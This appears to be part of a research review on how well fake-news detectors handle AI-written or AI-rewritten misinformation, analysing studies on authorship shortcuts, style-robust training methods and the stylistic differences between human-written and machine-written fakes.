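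The rewriting experiments described earlier, by Das and Dodge and by Mehdiyev, are the main recent measurements of how well detectors trained on human-written fakes perform on AI-written ones.

Averaged over Das and Dodge's three paraphrasing models, the loss of accuracy on COVID-19 news depended little on the type of detector:

| Type of detector | Average accuracy on originals | Average loss on paraphrases |
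|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language models (BERT, T5, Llama) | 93.3% | 3.3 points |
| Older neural networks (CNN, LSTM) | 92.2% | 3.7 points |
| Support vector machines and logistic regression | 90.2% | 2.9 points |
| Random forests | 88.9% | 3.0 points |
| Decision trees | 82.4% | 4.8 points |

A loss of 3 points corresponds to a small but real fall of about 0.06 in J. The fall could be larger in a proper transfer test, since it is unclear whether Das and Dodge retrained their detectors.

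Mehdiyev found larger losses with newer generators. Because these rewrote only the fakes, the number of false alarms could not change and the whole fall in F1 comes from missed fakes. From the F1 scores we can therefore estimate how many rewritten fakes each detector still caught in its worst case:

| Detector | F1 on originals | F1 on rewrites by three models | Rewrites caught in the worst case |
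|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based logistic regression | 0.977 | 0.856 to 0.916 | about 75% |
| Word-based support vector machine | 0.996 | 0.936 to 0.975 | about 88% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.987 | 0.857 to 0.929 | about 75% |
| DeBERTa-large | 0.985 | 0.738 to 0.894 | about 60% |

Mehdiyev concludes that a bigger detector isn't necessarily more robust, and the table supports this. But four detectors with one training run each are too little evidence for the stronger suggestion that scaling up is a liability. RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large are similar in size, and another run of DeBERTa-large might not have had the same weak spot.

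It's also unclear whether the 906 test fakes were among the articles used for training. If they were, the near-perfect scores on the originals partly reflect memorization, and the drop after rewriting is larger than it would be for fakes the detector had never seen.

The kind of training data probably matters more. Mehdiyev took the fakes from hyperpartisan websites and the true articles from mainstream political reporting, much of it apparently by Reuters. A simple classifier that looks only at words and word pairs reached an F1 of 0.996 on them, so the fakes and the true articles must have differed in very obvious ways. Detectors could do well by recognising partisan writing. When a model rewrote the fakes in another style, it would have removed much of the partisan style, and a detector that had learned to recognise little else would miss them.

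The largest reported loss, which Singh and colleagues cite, comes from a similar experiment by Wu, Guo and Hooi in 2024. Restyled articles lowered the F1 of trained detectors by up to about 38 per cent. The test sets disguised fakes as reputable news and true articles as tabloid stories, so that style would mislead the detectors. That is a fair test against a deliberate attacker, but ordinary AI-written news wouldn't swap the styles in this way.

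### Whether the false claim survived

If a model softens or corrects the false claim when it rewrites a fake, a detector that labels the result as true may be right.

Das and Dodge checked this with BERTScore, which scores the overall similarity of two texts by comparing what their words mean in context. BERTScore doesn't measure factual accuracy, so a paraphrase could drop a single "not" and still score highly. Das and Dodge also found that some high-scoring paraphrases had changed noticeably in tone. Nichani and colleagues used posts from the same COVID-19 collection and found factual errors in some rewrites whose overall linguistic profile closely matched the original. Some of the small loss in Das and Dodge's experiment could therefore come from items whose labels were no longer correct.

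Mehdiyev used the majority verdict of three AI judges, which approved at least 99 per cent of the rewrites judged from each generator. This check is better than a similarity score because it assessed the claim itself. However, two of the judges had also produced rewrites, so they sometimes graded their own output, and no person checked the verdicts. The manual review by Nichani and colleagues is more convincing, though it covered only one set of 800 short posts.

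### Rewritten fakes and freely written ones

Those who think detectors transfer to AI-written fakes can reply that most of these experiments start with a human-written fake and have a model restyle it. Restyling removes the features that a detector trained on human fakes has learned, and leaves the false claim in text that looks like ordinary reporting. A fake that a model writes from scratch has no human style to remove, and the model's own style can lead detectors to flag it, as Das and Dodge acknowledge from earlier work.

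The results for trained detectors fit this reply fairly well. CT-BERT lost only 5 percentage points on COVID-19 items that GPT-3 wrote from summaries alone, which is the closest any of these studies came to testing a trained detector on free writing. The losses of 10 points or more came from rewriting partisan articles in a different style or deliberately swapping the styles of true and false news.

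Chen and Shu's results fit less well, since both people and GPT-4 were generally worse at detecting expanded stories than reworded ones, although the model writing the stories had more freedom when expanding them. But those readers and models hadn't learned the style of a particular set of human fakes, so they weren't relying on it to spot new ones. The ChatGPT fakes that Su, Cardie and Nakov's detectors caught so well also began from existing articles, so starting from a human text isn't enough for a fake to escape detection. It may depend on whether the model imitates the original article or is told to change its style.

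The evidence shows that a detector's score on human-written fakes can predict poorly how well it catches the same lies after a model has rewritten them. Rewriting takes little effort for someone who wants to spread a known falsehood, so platforms have reason to test their detectors on rewritten fakes. But in the tests where the share caught can be calculated, trained detectors still caught most of the AI-written fakes, so the evidence doesn't establish that such fakes in general escape them.

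It is uncertain how closely either kind of test resembles real misinformation. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, finds that datasets of machine-generated misinformation are still few compared with human-written ones and that realistic benchmarks are lacking. If detectors catch freely written fakes mainly because they sound like a machine, the same detectors will also flag true reports written by a model.

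## The case that detectors recognise the writer and not the falsehood

Only a test that includes true machine-written articles can reveal this problem. In such tests, detectors ranged from fairly good to no better than guessing at telling a model's true articles from its false ones. Most of the difference came from which kinds of article the researchers trained the detectors on.

### True and false sentences by the same model

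Researchers have long used stylometry to identify who wrote a text and to detect deception, since people tend to write differently when they lie. Schuster and colleagues argued that detecting deception this way is much harder when a language model writes the text. A model generates false sentences by the same process as true ones, so their style reveals little about whether they are true.

To test this, they had Grover answer questions about CNN stories. They added each answer to the end of its story and removed the sentence that held the original answer. They discarded the 29 per cent of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false by hand.

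They also put falsehoods into *New York Times* articles by deleting some uses of "not" or "no" and adding the same number elsewhere, in places where GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, rated the word as likely. They fine-tuned Grover's own detector separately for each task, and for comparison had it tell machine-written text from human-written text as well:

| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
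|---|---|
| Human-written articles, with or without a final sentence by GPT-2 | 95% |
| Answers by people and answers by Grover | 83% |
| Grover's true answers and its false ones | 71% |
| Original articles and articles with ten changed negations | 65% |
| Original articles and articles with two changed negations | 53% |

The detector could find a single machine-written sentence at the end of a long article, but it was much less reliable at judging whether such a sentence was true. Its accuracy on truth was 71 per cent (a J of about 0.42), and some of that may have come from the length of the answers. A single wrong statement made an answer false, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length scored 56 per cent. On false answers of ten words or fewer, the detector's accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

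The negation experiment is weaker evidence about machine authorship. Almost every word in the altered articles came from a human journalist, so the same changes would be just as hard to detect if a person had made them by hand.

Volunteers also judged about 100 examples from each experiment. One volunteer, working from Grover's answers alone, reached an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. Another, who could look things up, reached 0.84. These figures are rough because each condition had only one person, but they support Schuster and colleagues' recommendation to check claims against outside sources.

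Recent systems have a similar weakness. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) tested detectors on 6,798 fake articles produced with different combinations of human and AI work. Language models that reason before answering scored almost perfectly on entirely fabricated stories, but were still unreliable on stories that mixed truth with falsehood.

None of this measures forward transfer, because Schuster and colleagues trained their detector on Grover's own true and false answers. A single sentence also gives a detector few clues. Whole articles may contain more, which would help explain why detectors trained only on human-written news did fairly well on ChatGPT's articles.

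### Near-perfect scores that don't measure transfer

In 2023, Su, Zhuo and colleagues reported that their ten detectors caught between 98 and nearly 100 per cent of ChatGPT's fakes in GossipCop++, but only 56 to 78 per cent of the human-written ones. They concluded that detectors tend to label text by language models as fake whether or not it is true.

The training set contained equal numbers of machine-written and human-written fakes, so this isn't forward transfer. People had written all the true articles, so the detectors could label an article fake just by recognising machine writing.

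The paper's abstract makes the mistake easier by describing a bias in "many existing detectors". Das and Dodge cite the result as showing that detectors are more likely to flag AI-written text, but don't mention what those detectors were trained on. The bias also can't explain Su, Cardie and Nakov's results for detectors trained only on human-written text, although they propose that it does, because those detectors had seen no machine-written fakes to learn it from.

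Su, Zhuo and colleagues then had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles and ran the same detectors on them. RoBERTa-large, which had caught 99.9 per cent of the machine-written fakes, labelled only 24.2 per cent of the paraphrased true articles correctly. The other nine detectors labelled between 31 and 58 per cent correctly. RoBERTa-large's J was about 0.24 on machine-written news, compared with 0.59 on human-written news.

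Some of these alarms could have been justified if ChatGPT introduced errors while paraphrasing. Two of the researchers rated a sample of the paraphrases for readability, credibility and style, and software compared the overall meaning of the paraphrases and the originals, but neither check covered individual facts. But paraphrasing errors are very unlikely to explain why RoBERTa-large rejected three quarters of the articles.

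### Changing who wrote the training articles

The mixed-training experiments by Su, Cardie and Nakov show how the bias arises. They kept the numbers of true and fake training articles equal and varied how many of each came from ChatGPT. These are the results for RoBERTa-large on GossipCop++, with class accuracy in per cent:

| True articles in training | Fakes in training | HR | MR | HF | MF | J, human-written | J, machine-written |
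|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | All human | 83.7 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 85.4 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| All human | One third machine | 77.3 | 21.5 | 80.4 | 99.6 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Half machine | All human | 75.9 | 97.2 | 79.9 | 20.4 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Half machine | All machine | 95.2 | 79.7 | 26.2 | 99.6 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| All machine | All human | 29.0 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 4.4 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| All machine | One third machine | 18.1 | 89.4 | 95.5 | 98.0 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
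| Half machine | Half machine | 66.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 99.3 | 0.51 | 0.86 |

When ChatGPT's fakes replaced a third of the human-written ones, the detector's accuracy on machine-written fakes rose from 85.4 to 99.6 per cent, but its accuracy on true machine-written news fell from 79.9 to 21.5 per cent. J on machine-written news fell from 0.65 to 0.21, a decline that testing only on fakes would have missed.

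RoBERTa-large was the most extreme case. Averaged over all ten detectors, false alarms on true machine-written news rose from 16 to 60 per cent, and J fell from 0.59 to 0.39. That is still a large loss from a change that a developer might make to keep a detector up to date.

When trained on each of the four mixtures in the table that leave out exactly one of the four classes, RoBERTa-large got only 18 to 26 per cent of the missing class right. A detector can therefore learn to treat machine writing as a sign of either truth or falsehood. For example, when the training data had no machine-written fakes, every machine-written article in it was true, so the detector called most machine-written articles true.

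The detectors' bias against machine writing therefore comes from their training data. They learn whatever connection between author and label the data contains, so they can also become biased against human writing. When all the true training articles came from ChatGPT and two thirds of the fakes came from people, RoBERTa-large flagged 82 per cent of the true human-written articles as fake.

Training only on human-written news leaves out both MR and MF, and so avoids the shortcut altogether.

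### Whether any sense of truth remains

Su, Cardie and Nakov conclude that even the biased detectors had learned something about whether machine-written articles were true. A detector that responded only to machine writing would accept true and false articles by ChatGPT at the same rate. After training with one third machine-written fakes, RoBERTa-large accepted only 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT's fakes but 21.5 per cent of its true articles, and BERT-large accepted 54.6 per cent of the true ones.

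That conclusion also assumes that ChatGPT's true articles looked as machine-written as its fakes, and they may not have. ChatGPT made up the fakes from a title and a short description, but it produced the true news by paraphrasing existing articles, so more of the human author's phrasing may have survived. A detector that measured only how machine-like a text was could then accept more of the true articles than the fakes, even if it could not tell true from false.

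The same difference could explain the largest change in the table. When all the true training articles came from ChatGPT and all the fakes from people, RoBERTa-large caught 4.4 per cent of the machine-written fakes. Adding some machine-written fakes to the training data raised that to 98.0 per cent. Su, Cardie and Nakov take this as a hint that truth is easier to judge in machine-written articles, but the detector could also have learned to tell invented articles from paraphrased ones.

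The human-only condition is better evidence that something other than authorship carries over, because those detectors had no examples of ChatGPT's inventions or paraphrases to learn from.

### Who else a detector of machine writing might flag

It isn't clear which signs of machine writing the fake-news detectors used. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) examined detectors built to recognise AI text and found that they rely on how predictable the text is to a language model. Between 87 and 98 per cent of the output from 2025 commercial models was more predictable than the median piece of professional journalism of the same length. Formal human writing is also fairly predictable, and one public detector, when set for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, flagged 56 per cent of formal essays by people as AI-written.

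A fake-news detector that learned the same cue might therefore also reject polished human reporting. This seems to have been a smaller problem for celebrity news, where RoBERTa-large's accuracy on true human-written articles fell only from 83.7 to 77.3 per cent when a third of the training fakes were machine-written.

True reports that a person wrote and a model polished are probably at greater risk of being flagged as false. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested AI-text detectors on 14,700 texts with varying amounts of AI polishing. On average, the detectors classified as AI-generated 46 per cent of the texts polished by a small Llama 2 model and 23 per cent of those polished by DeepSeek-V3. A fake-news detector that treated signs of AI writing as evidence of falsehood could penalise a reporter for using a model to correct grammar.

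### Adding true machine-written news to the training data

The obvious fix is to also train the detector on true articles written by a machine. When Su, Zhuo and colleagues added ChatGPT's paraphrases of real news to the training data, RoBERTa-large's accuracy rose from 24 to 91 per cent on paraphrased true articles and from 78 to 84 per cent on human-written fakes. All ten detectors improved on both classes in GossipCop++.

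The table that reports these gains doesn't include human-written true news, so the higher catch of human-written fakes could simply mean that the detectors had become quicker to flag anything a person wrote. The later experiments by Su, Cardie and Nakov suggest that this is largely what happened. They included a nearly identical pair of training sets, in which half the fakes came from ChatGPT and the true articles came either from people alone or from people and ChatGPT equally:

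| RoBERTa-large | HR | MR | HF | MF | J, human-written | J, machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without true machine-written news | 80.7% | 19.5% | 75.4% | 99.8% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| With true machine-written news | 66.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 99.3% | 0.51 | 0.86 |

The detector caught about 9 percentage points more of the human-written fakes, but it also wrongly flagged 14 points more of the true articles by people. This may be partly because the share of human-written training articles that were true fell from two thirds in the first training set to half in the second, which made the detector more likely to label human writing as fake.

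The repair still worked as intended for machine-written news. But Su, Cardie and Nakov prefer training only on human-written news within a single domain, because accuracy is then more even across the four classes. They also advise including a smaller share of machine-written news in the training data than the detector will encounter in use.

The balanced mixture looks better on discrimination scores than that advice implies. Compared with human-only training, it lowered the ten detectors' average J on human-written news from 0.53 to 0.47, but raised it on machine-written news from 0.59 to 0.86. The gain may be partly specific to ChatGPT and these prompts, since the training data now included examples of how ChatGPT's inventions differed from its paraphrases. A test with a different generator would show how much of the gain remains.

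Su, Zhuo and colleagues also tried removing the shortcut from the input. They trained simple classifiers on measured features of the language, then kept only the features that didn't differ significantly between human-written and machine-written fakes. For logistic regression on GossipCop++, accuracy on machine-written fakes fell from 96 to 87 per cent, while accuracy on human-written fakes rose from 47 to 54 per cent. But accuracy on true human-written articles fell from 77 to 72 per cent. The classifier was labelling more human-written articles as fake, but it barely improved at telling the fake ones from the true ones, with J on human-written news rising only from 0.24 to 0.25.

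### One shortcut replaced by another

In their study of Urdu news, Ali and colleagues avoided comparing invented articles with paraphrased ones. They had GPT-4o rewrite both the true and the fake items from four datasets with the same five prompts, so the prompt could not reveal which were fake.

They then compared a single model that sorted items into all four classes with a pair of separate models, one judging only whether a machine had written the item and the other only whether it was fake. The pair did better on every dataset. With all the data combined, it got both answers right for 87 per cent of items, compared with 81 per cent for the single model. The pair's F1 was 0.91 for human-written fakes and 0.88 for machine-written ones, and the scores for true news were similarly close.

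This suggests that a detector can judge both authors' work about equally well if it learns from true and false examples by each. The scores may be somewhat inflated, however, because a random split of the data can put an article in the training set and its paraphrase in the test set.

Balancing the authors also left the detector another shortcut, the length of the item. In the largest dataset, which is mostly headlines, the human-written fakes averaged 59 words and the true items 19, and GPT-4o's versions kept that difference. After training on this dataset, the detector labelled nearly everything in two collections of longer articles as fake, apparently because of the length. It was still good at recognising which of them GPT-4o had written.

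Shortcuts like this don't depend on generative models. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) checks a popular collection of human-written news for such shortcuts. Published detectors score above 99 per cent on public collections of this kind, even though judging whether a claim is true usually requires evidence from outside the text. The audit deliberately uses simple classifiers, on the reasoning that a higher score on a badly flawed benchmark reflects the benchmark and not the detector.

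### Training detectors to ignore style

Several newer methods show a detector the same story in different styles and train it to give every version the same label. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) introduced one called SheepDog. For each training article, true or false, GPT-3.5 writes one version in a neutral or professional tone and another in a sensational or emotional tone. The true and false articles then come with the same amount of machine writing, so authorship no longer predicts the label.

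SheepDog minimises the sum of three penalties:

L = L_news + L_style + L_attr

L_news is the usual penalty for a wrong verdict on the original article. L_style measures how much the predicted probabilities for the two rewritten versions differ from those for the original. L_attr trains the detector to predict which reasons for calling an article fake, such as a lack of credible sources, GPT-3.5 picked from a list.

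Wu and colleagues tested it on original human-written articles and on versions in which GPT-3.5 had rewritten the fakes in the style of CNN and the true articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. The scores are F1, averaged over true and fake news:

| Collection | RoBERTa, originals | SheepDog, originals | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4% | 88.4% | 76.2% | 81.0% |
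| GossipCop | 74.1% | 75.8% | 71.0% | 74.5% |
| LUN | 82.1% | 93.0% | 52.5% | 85.6% |

SheepDog did at least as well as ordinary RoBERTa on the human-written articles and better on the restyled ones. The largest gain was on LUN, whose fakes are satire, hoaxes and propaganda, all with distinctive styles. Almost all of the improvement came from the rewritten training articles. Without them, SheepDog's score on restyled LUN articles fell to 53.3 per cent, while removing the reasons lowered it only to 84.8 per cent.

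The drop of about 38 F1 points that Singh and colleagues cite comes from the same paper, but it was for a Llama 2 model that had not been trained for the task. The largest drop for a trained detector was 32 points.

SheepDog uses a fixed list of tones, and a detector might adapt only to those. *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdStyle, which uses a language model to search for new ones. In each of ten rounds, the model proposes 30 rewriting instructions and receives feedback on how much each one confuses the current detector. AdStyle keeps three that confuse the detector, preserve the meaning and differ from one another, and adds the rewritten articles to the training data. Some of the chosen instructions asked for styles that no newspaper would use, such as a "chaotic and disorganized tone".

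AdStyle reached an average AUROC of 0.940 on PolitiFact articles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in the styles of four publications, compared with 0.901 for SheepDog and 0.855 for an ordinary detector. AdStyle scored 0.946 on the original articles. When Gemini Pro did the rewriting, AdStyle fell to 0.912 but beat SheepDog's 0.890, so its advantage wasn't limited to GPT-3.5's writing. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms at the threshold a platform uses.

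Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, report the errors on true and fake articles separately. Their method, AdSent, has a language model rewrite every article in a neutral tone, both in training and before each verdict, and fine-tunes a Llama 3.1 model on the results. They compared it with SheepDog on original articles and on neutral rewrites:

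| Test articles | Detector | True articles recognised | Fakes caught | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, originals | SheepDog | 91% | 88% | 0.79 |
| PolitiFact, originals | AdSent | 96% | 84% | 0.80 |
| PolitiFact, neutral rewrites | SheepDog | 69% | 98% | 0.67 |
| PolitiFact, neutral rewrites | AdSent | 91% | 84% | 0.76 |
| GossipCop, neutral rewrites | SheepDog | 7% | 96% | 0.04 |
| GossipCop, neutral rewrites | AdSent | 89% | 72% | 0.61 |

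On GossipCop, SheepDog caught nearly every rewritten fake but also flagged 93 per cent of the true articles. Qwen2.5, which had not been trained for the task, correctly labelled 99 per cent of the same true articles but caught only 4 per cent of the fakes. This gives it a J of 0.03, similar to SheepDog's.

SheepDog's collapse is surprising, because its training had included neutral rewrites and Wu and colleagues had found that it performed almost as well on restyled GossipCop articles. The collapse was seen in a single run, and the cause could be the different rewriting model or something in how Tahmasebi and colleagues trained SheepDog. The comparison also favours AdSent, which was trained on the kind of neutral rewrite used in the test. Even so, AdSent caught the same share of PolitiFact fakes before and after rewriting and lost only a few points on true articles, as expected of a detector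 that doesn't depend on who wrote the article.

All three methods put AI-rewritten articles into the training data, so their results measure how well developers can prepare a detector for AI-written fakes. They don't show whether training on human-written fakes alone is enough. The main tests also start from existing human-written articles, so they don't show how the methods would handle a false story that a model generated without a human-written source.

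## How human-written and AI-written fakes differ

A detector can use authorship as a shortcut only if AI-written fakes differ measurably from human-written news. Some differences are in form, such as punctuation, word choice and length, which a writer could change without changing the claim. Others are in content, such as an invented expert or a made-up statistic. A detector that takes only the text as input may respond to both kinds, but it can't check whether the expert exists.

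### Style and vocabulary

Su, Zhuo and colleagues compared ChatGPT's fakes with human-written news using the News Landscape (NELA) features, which are counts and scores that software computes from an article's text. They fall into six groups:

- style: punctuation, capital letters and parts of speech
- complexity: word length, and formulas that estimate how hard a text is to read
- bias: hedging words, reporting verbs and opinion words
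- affect: positive and negative emotion
- moral language: words about authority or purity, for example
- events: mentions of dates

For each feature, the researchers compared the averages of the three classes two at a time with Tukey's test, a standard check on whether such gaps could be due to chance. They list 48 features for GossipCop++ and 53 for PolitiFact++ on which at least two classes differed. The approximate number that differed in each comparison was:

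| Classes compared | GossipCop++ | PolitiFact++ |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's fakes and human-written true news | 45 | 39 |
| ChatGPT's fakes and human-written fakes | 34 | 28 |
| Human-written fakes and human-written true news | 12 | 27 |

ChatGPT's fake celebrity stories differed from human-written true news in many more ways than the human-written fakes did. Su, Zhuo and colleagues use this to explain the detectors' bias against machine writing.

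The counts don't show how large the differences were. GossipCop++ has about 4,000 articles in each class, so a gap of a twentieth of a standard deviation would be statistically significant. PolitiFact++ has only 97 fakes of each kind, so a gap must be about a third of a standard deviation to be significant. The 27 differences between human-written political fakes and true news are therefore fairly substantial, though the tenfold difference in length between those two classes may account for some of them.

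It is also unclear which class scored higher on each feature, because the published signs appear to be reversed. Going by those signs, ChatGPT's fakes had more words than human-written true news in both collections, but Su, Cardie and Nakov measured the same collections and found that the human-written true articles were generally the longest. If all the signs are reversed, ChatGPT's celebrity fakes had longer words, more adjectives and more hedging than the human-written ones, and fewer exclamation marks, numbers, names and dates. That would fit the way ChatGPT usually wrote in 2023.

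Removing the features that identified ChatGPT's writing barely helped simple classifiers judge human-written celebrity news. It worked better on political news, where the researchers also kept features that separated human-written fakes from true articles. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no rules, then caught 69 per cent of the human-written fakes instead of 59 per cent, without falsely flagging more true articles by people. The share of ChatGPT's fakes it caught fell from 93 to 81 per cent. These figures are rough because the collection is so small, but they suggest that removing cues about authorship doesn't always make a detector worse at judging human-written news.

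### Length

Su, Cardie and Nakov found that human-written fake and true articles in GossipCop++ have similar length distributions, both of them wide. The fakes average 564 words and 22 sentences. ChatGPT's articles, especially its fakes, tend to be shorter and cluster around particular lengths. Its paraphrases of true news also have a different length distribution from the originals.

In human-written celebrity news, true and false articles hardly differ in length, so a detector trained only on these articles can learn little from length. Once the training data include ChatGPT's articles, length becomes a clue to whether a human or ChatGPT wrote an article and, among ChatGPT's articles, to whether the story is false. Even a detector that processes only the first few hundred words can use this clue when an article ends before that point.

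Detectors trained entirely on ChatGPT's articles did very poorly on human-written news, perhaps partly because they relied on length. A classifier that used only length, like the one Schuster and colleagues tried on Grover's answers, would show how much this matters.

The AI-written articles may cluster in length because of how the researchers generated them. ChatGPT wrote each fake from a title and a short description, without a target length, so it probably produced articles of its usual length. Someone who asked for articles of varied lengths could remove this cue without changing any of the false claims.

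### How much depends on the prompt

The same model can produce fakes that are very different from human-written ones or fairly similar to them. Su, Zhuo and colleagues measured this with MAUVE (Pillutla et al., 2021), a score of how similar two collections of text are.

To compute it, a language model first turns every text into an embedding. Software then groups similar embeddings from both collections into clusters. The share of a collection's texts in each cluster gives that collection's distribution, P for one collection and Q for the other. If the human-written fakes are spread across many clusters and the AI-written ones are concentrated in a few, P and Q will be very different.

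The next step is to compare each distribution with mixtures of the two:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for every λ between 0 and 1

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R), measures how badly the mixture R matches P, and is 0 if they are identical. For a fixed positive constant c, MAUVE plots exp(−c·KL(Q‖R)) against exp(−c·KL(P‖R)) for all values of λ and takes the area under the curve. The score is 100 per cent if P and Q are identical and close to 0 if they barely overlap.

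When the researchers simply asked ChatGPT for fake news articles, the articles scored 3.1 per cent against PolitiFact's human-written fakes and 1.2 per cent against GossipCop's. With Structured Mimicry Prompting, the scores rose to 72.5 and 71.8 per cent.

Part of that increase comes from differences in subject matter rather than style. The careful method gave ChatGPT the title and description of a human-written fake, while the plain request let it choose its own subject. MAUVE scores reflect both subject matter and style, so stories about invented scientific breakthroughs would score badly against celebrity gossip even if they were written in the same style. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same subjects.

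Detectors trained on some of these fakes caught nearly all of the others, so a MAUVE score of about 72 per cent also doesn't mean that the fakes are hard to detect. MAUVE compares whole collections of text, while a classifier can separate two collections using a single reliable difference.

### Emotion and tone

In their study of COVID-19 misinformation, Zhou and colleagues compared the wording of GPT-3's fakes and human-written ones with LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories. The percentages show how much more or less often GPT-3 used each kind of word, relative to the human-written average:

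| Kind of word | All items | News | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet slang | −97% | −95% | −97% |
| Emotion | +39% | +27% | +46% |
| Anxiety | +59% | +20%* | +107% |
| Cause and effect | +50% | +49% | +50% |
| Tentativeness | +52% | +52% | +52% |
| Certainty | +10%* | +7%* | +11%* |
| Risk | +67% | +49% | +81% |

*Not statistically significant.*

GPT-3 used almost no slang, but it used more emotional language than human writers did, particularly in social media posts. A calm tone therefore may not fully explain why AI-written fakes escape detection.

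However, some of the human-written items may not be the original fakes. Much of the collection came from a database of fact-checks at Poynter, a journalism institute. One item reports that people had shared a photo hundreds of times with the claim that it showed two Italian doctors who had died of COVID-19. This reads like a fact-checker's description of a hoax, whereas GPT-3's version announces the deaths "with great sadness". The words most typical of the human-written items included "post", "image" and "quote", which also suggests that such descriptions were fairly common. If so, they would make GPT-3's fakes seem more emotional, relative to human-written fakes, than they were.

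A model's fakes can also be more emotional on average and still include some calm ones that a detector misses. Many of the 27 fakes that CT-BERT missed were calm.

Das and Dodge used LIME to look for a more direct link between tone and errors. LIME estimates how much each word contributed to a verdict by removing words and seeing how the verdict changes. In one case, BERT correctly labelled a human-written item as fake, and words such as "hoax" counted heavily towards the verdict. Llama's paraphrase included wording about verifying accuracy and an essential tip, and BERT labelled it true. A sentiment program scored the original as 0.58 negative and 0.01 positive, and the paraphrase 0.08 negative and 0.21 positive.

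They then measured the change in sentiment for every item:

S = (P_h − N_h) − (P_l − N_l)

P and N are the positive and negative scores, h is the human-written text and l is the paraphrase. For the example above, S is (0.01 − 0.58) − (0.21 − 0.08) = −0.70, a large shift towards positive wording. Among GPT's paraphrases of the COVID-19 items, 6.9 per cent had a shift of more than 0.5 in either direction.

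That shows paraphrasing can change an item's tone, but Das and Dodge didn't test whether detectors misjudged items whose tone had changed more often than the others. They acknowledge that their measure is unvalidated and that the explanation needs a fuller study. Better evidence that tone affects detectors comes from the experiments described earlier in which researchers deliberately changed the tone, such as those by Singh and colleagues and by Tahmasebi and colleagues.

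Tone can also change because the claim has changed. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) asked GPT-4o to turn ten true South African news articles into fakes while keeping their tone and length. A sentiment program still gave the true articles an average score of 16.7 and the fakes −2.7. This isn't surprising, since the fakes spread disinformation about the main person in each story. Readability hardly changed, going from 33.7 for the true articles to 31.4 for the fakes on the Flesch scale, where higher means easier. A detector that picked up this change in sentiment would be responding partly to the false content, although plenty of true news is negative too.

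### Invented details and sources

The clearest difference in content is that the model adds detail. Zhou and colleagues compared all 500 of GPT-3's items with the human-written versions and found added detail in 68 per cent. For example, one human-written item said that unnamed doctors claimed inhaling steam could eradicate the virus. GPT-3's version named a specialist at an American university hospital and quoted the specialist explaining how the treatment worked.

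GPT-3 had only a short summary to work from, so it had to make up most of the detail in each article. A model that paraphrases a complete fake needs to invent much less. The study's findings may therefore apply more to fakes expanded from a brief claim than to AI-written fakes in general.

About 30 per cent of GPT-3's items added a conclusion, for instance by linking one event to a wider trend or urging readers to act. Zhou and colleagues also compared the evidence offered in 120 pairs of items:

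| Feature | Human-written | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 5% | 14% |
| Experts, studies or authorities as evidence | 13% | 26% |
| Photos, videos or documents as evidence | 28% | 24% |
| Assertive wording, such as "must" | 11% | 32% |

The difference for photos, videos and documents could be due to chance, but the other differences are too large to be. The use of experts and authorities rose most in news items, from 7 to 32 per cent. GPT-3 was also more assertive than the human writers, even though it acknowledged uncertainty more often. The two are compatible, because a writer can tell readers firmly what to do and still add that more research is needed.

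Such details can mislead a detector that has learned to associate official sources with true news. Of CT-BERT's 27 misses, 13 mixed some accurate information with the false claim, such as real stay-at-home orders offered as an explanation for false case numbers. The false claim is harder to find in these cases because much of the text would also appear in a true report. A human fact-checker, however, can look up a named doctor or a specific study.

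GPT-4o's South African fakes show that changing a small part of a true article can make it fake. In one, GPT-4o kept the structure and most of the facts of a report about a police commissioner's accusations against senior officials, but added unnamed government insiders who attributed the accusations to a personal grudge. A detector would therefore have to judge the added allegation itself, and nothing in the wording proves that it was invented.

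### What readers notice

Readers don't seem to be good at recognising machine-written news. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth and colleagues collected 2,318 ratings of texts written by people and by six language models. On a scale from certainly machine to certainly human, the average scores for human-written and machine-written texts differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

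The result is less conclusive than it sounds because about 98 per cent of the texts were machine-written, which left little human writing for comparison. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since 1,054 participants who each rated at least five texts would have produced more than 5,000 ratings. The study suggests that experience helps a little, as people who described themselves as familiar with fake news were somewhat better at judging who wrote a text (a correlation of 0.35) and whether it was legitimate (0.29). After about 30 texts, accuracy fell and participants increasingly answered "fake", which would be a problem for anyone reviewing posts all day.

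Even when readers can't tell that a machine wrote a text, they may find it more or less convincing than a person's writing. Chen and Shu's ten readers, described earlier, believed ChatGPT's rewritten fakes more often than human-written ones. *Artificial intelligence can seem more human than actual humans on social media* (Dolan, 2023) reports a similar result from an experiment with tweets, in which GPT-3 both informed and misled people more effectively than human users did.

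That advantage doesn't necessarily make AI-written fakes spread further. In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (2024), participants were willing to share human-written fakes 11.6 per cent of the time and AI-written ones 11.9 per cent. The difference was not significant, even in a second analysis that allowed for differences between participants. Willingness to share is only an indirect measure of belief, since people can share a story because it is funny or fits their politics.

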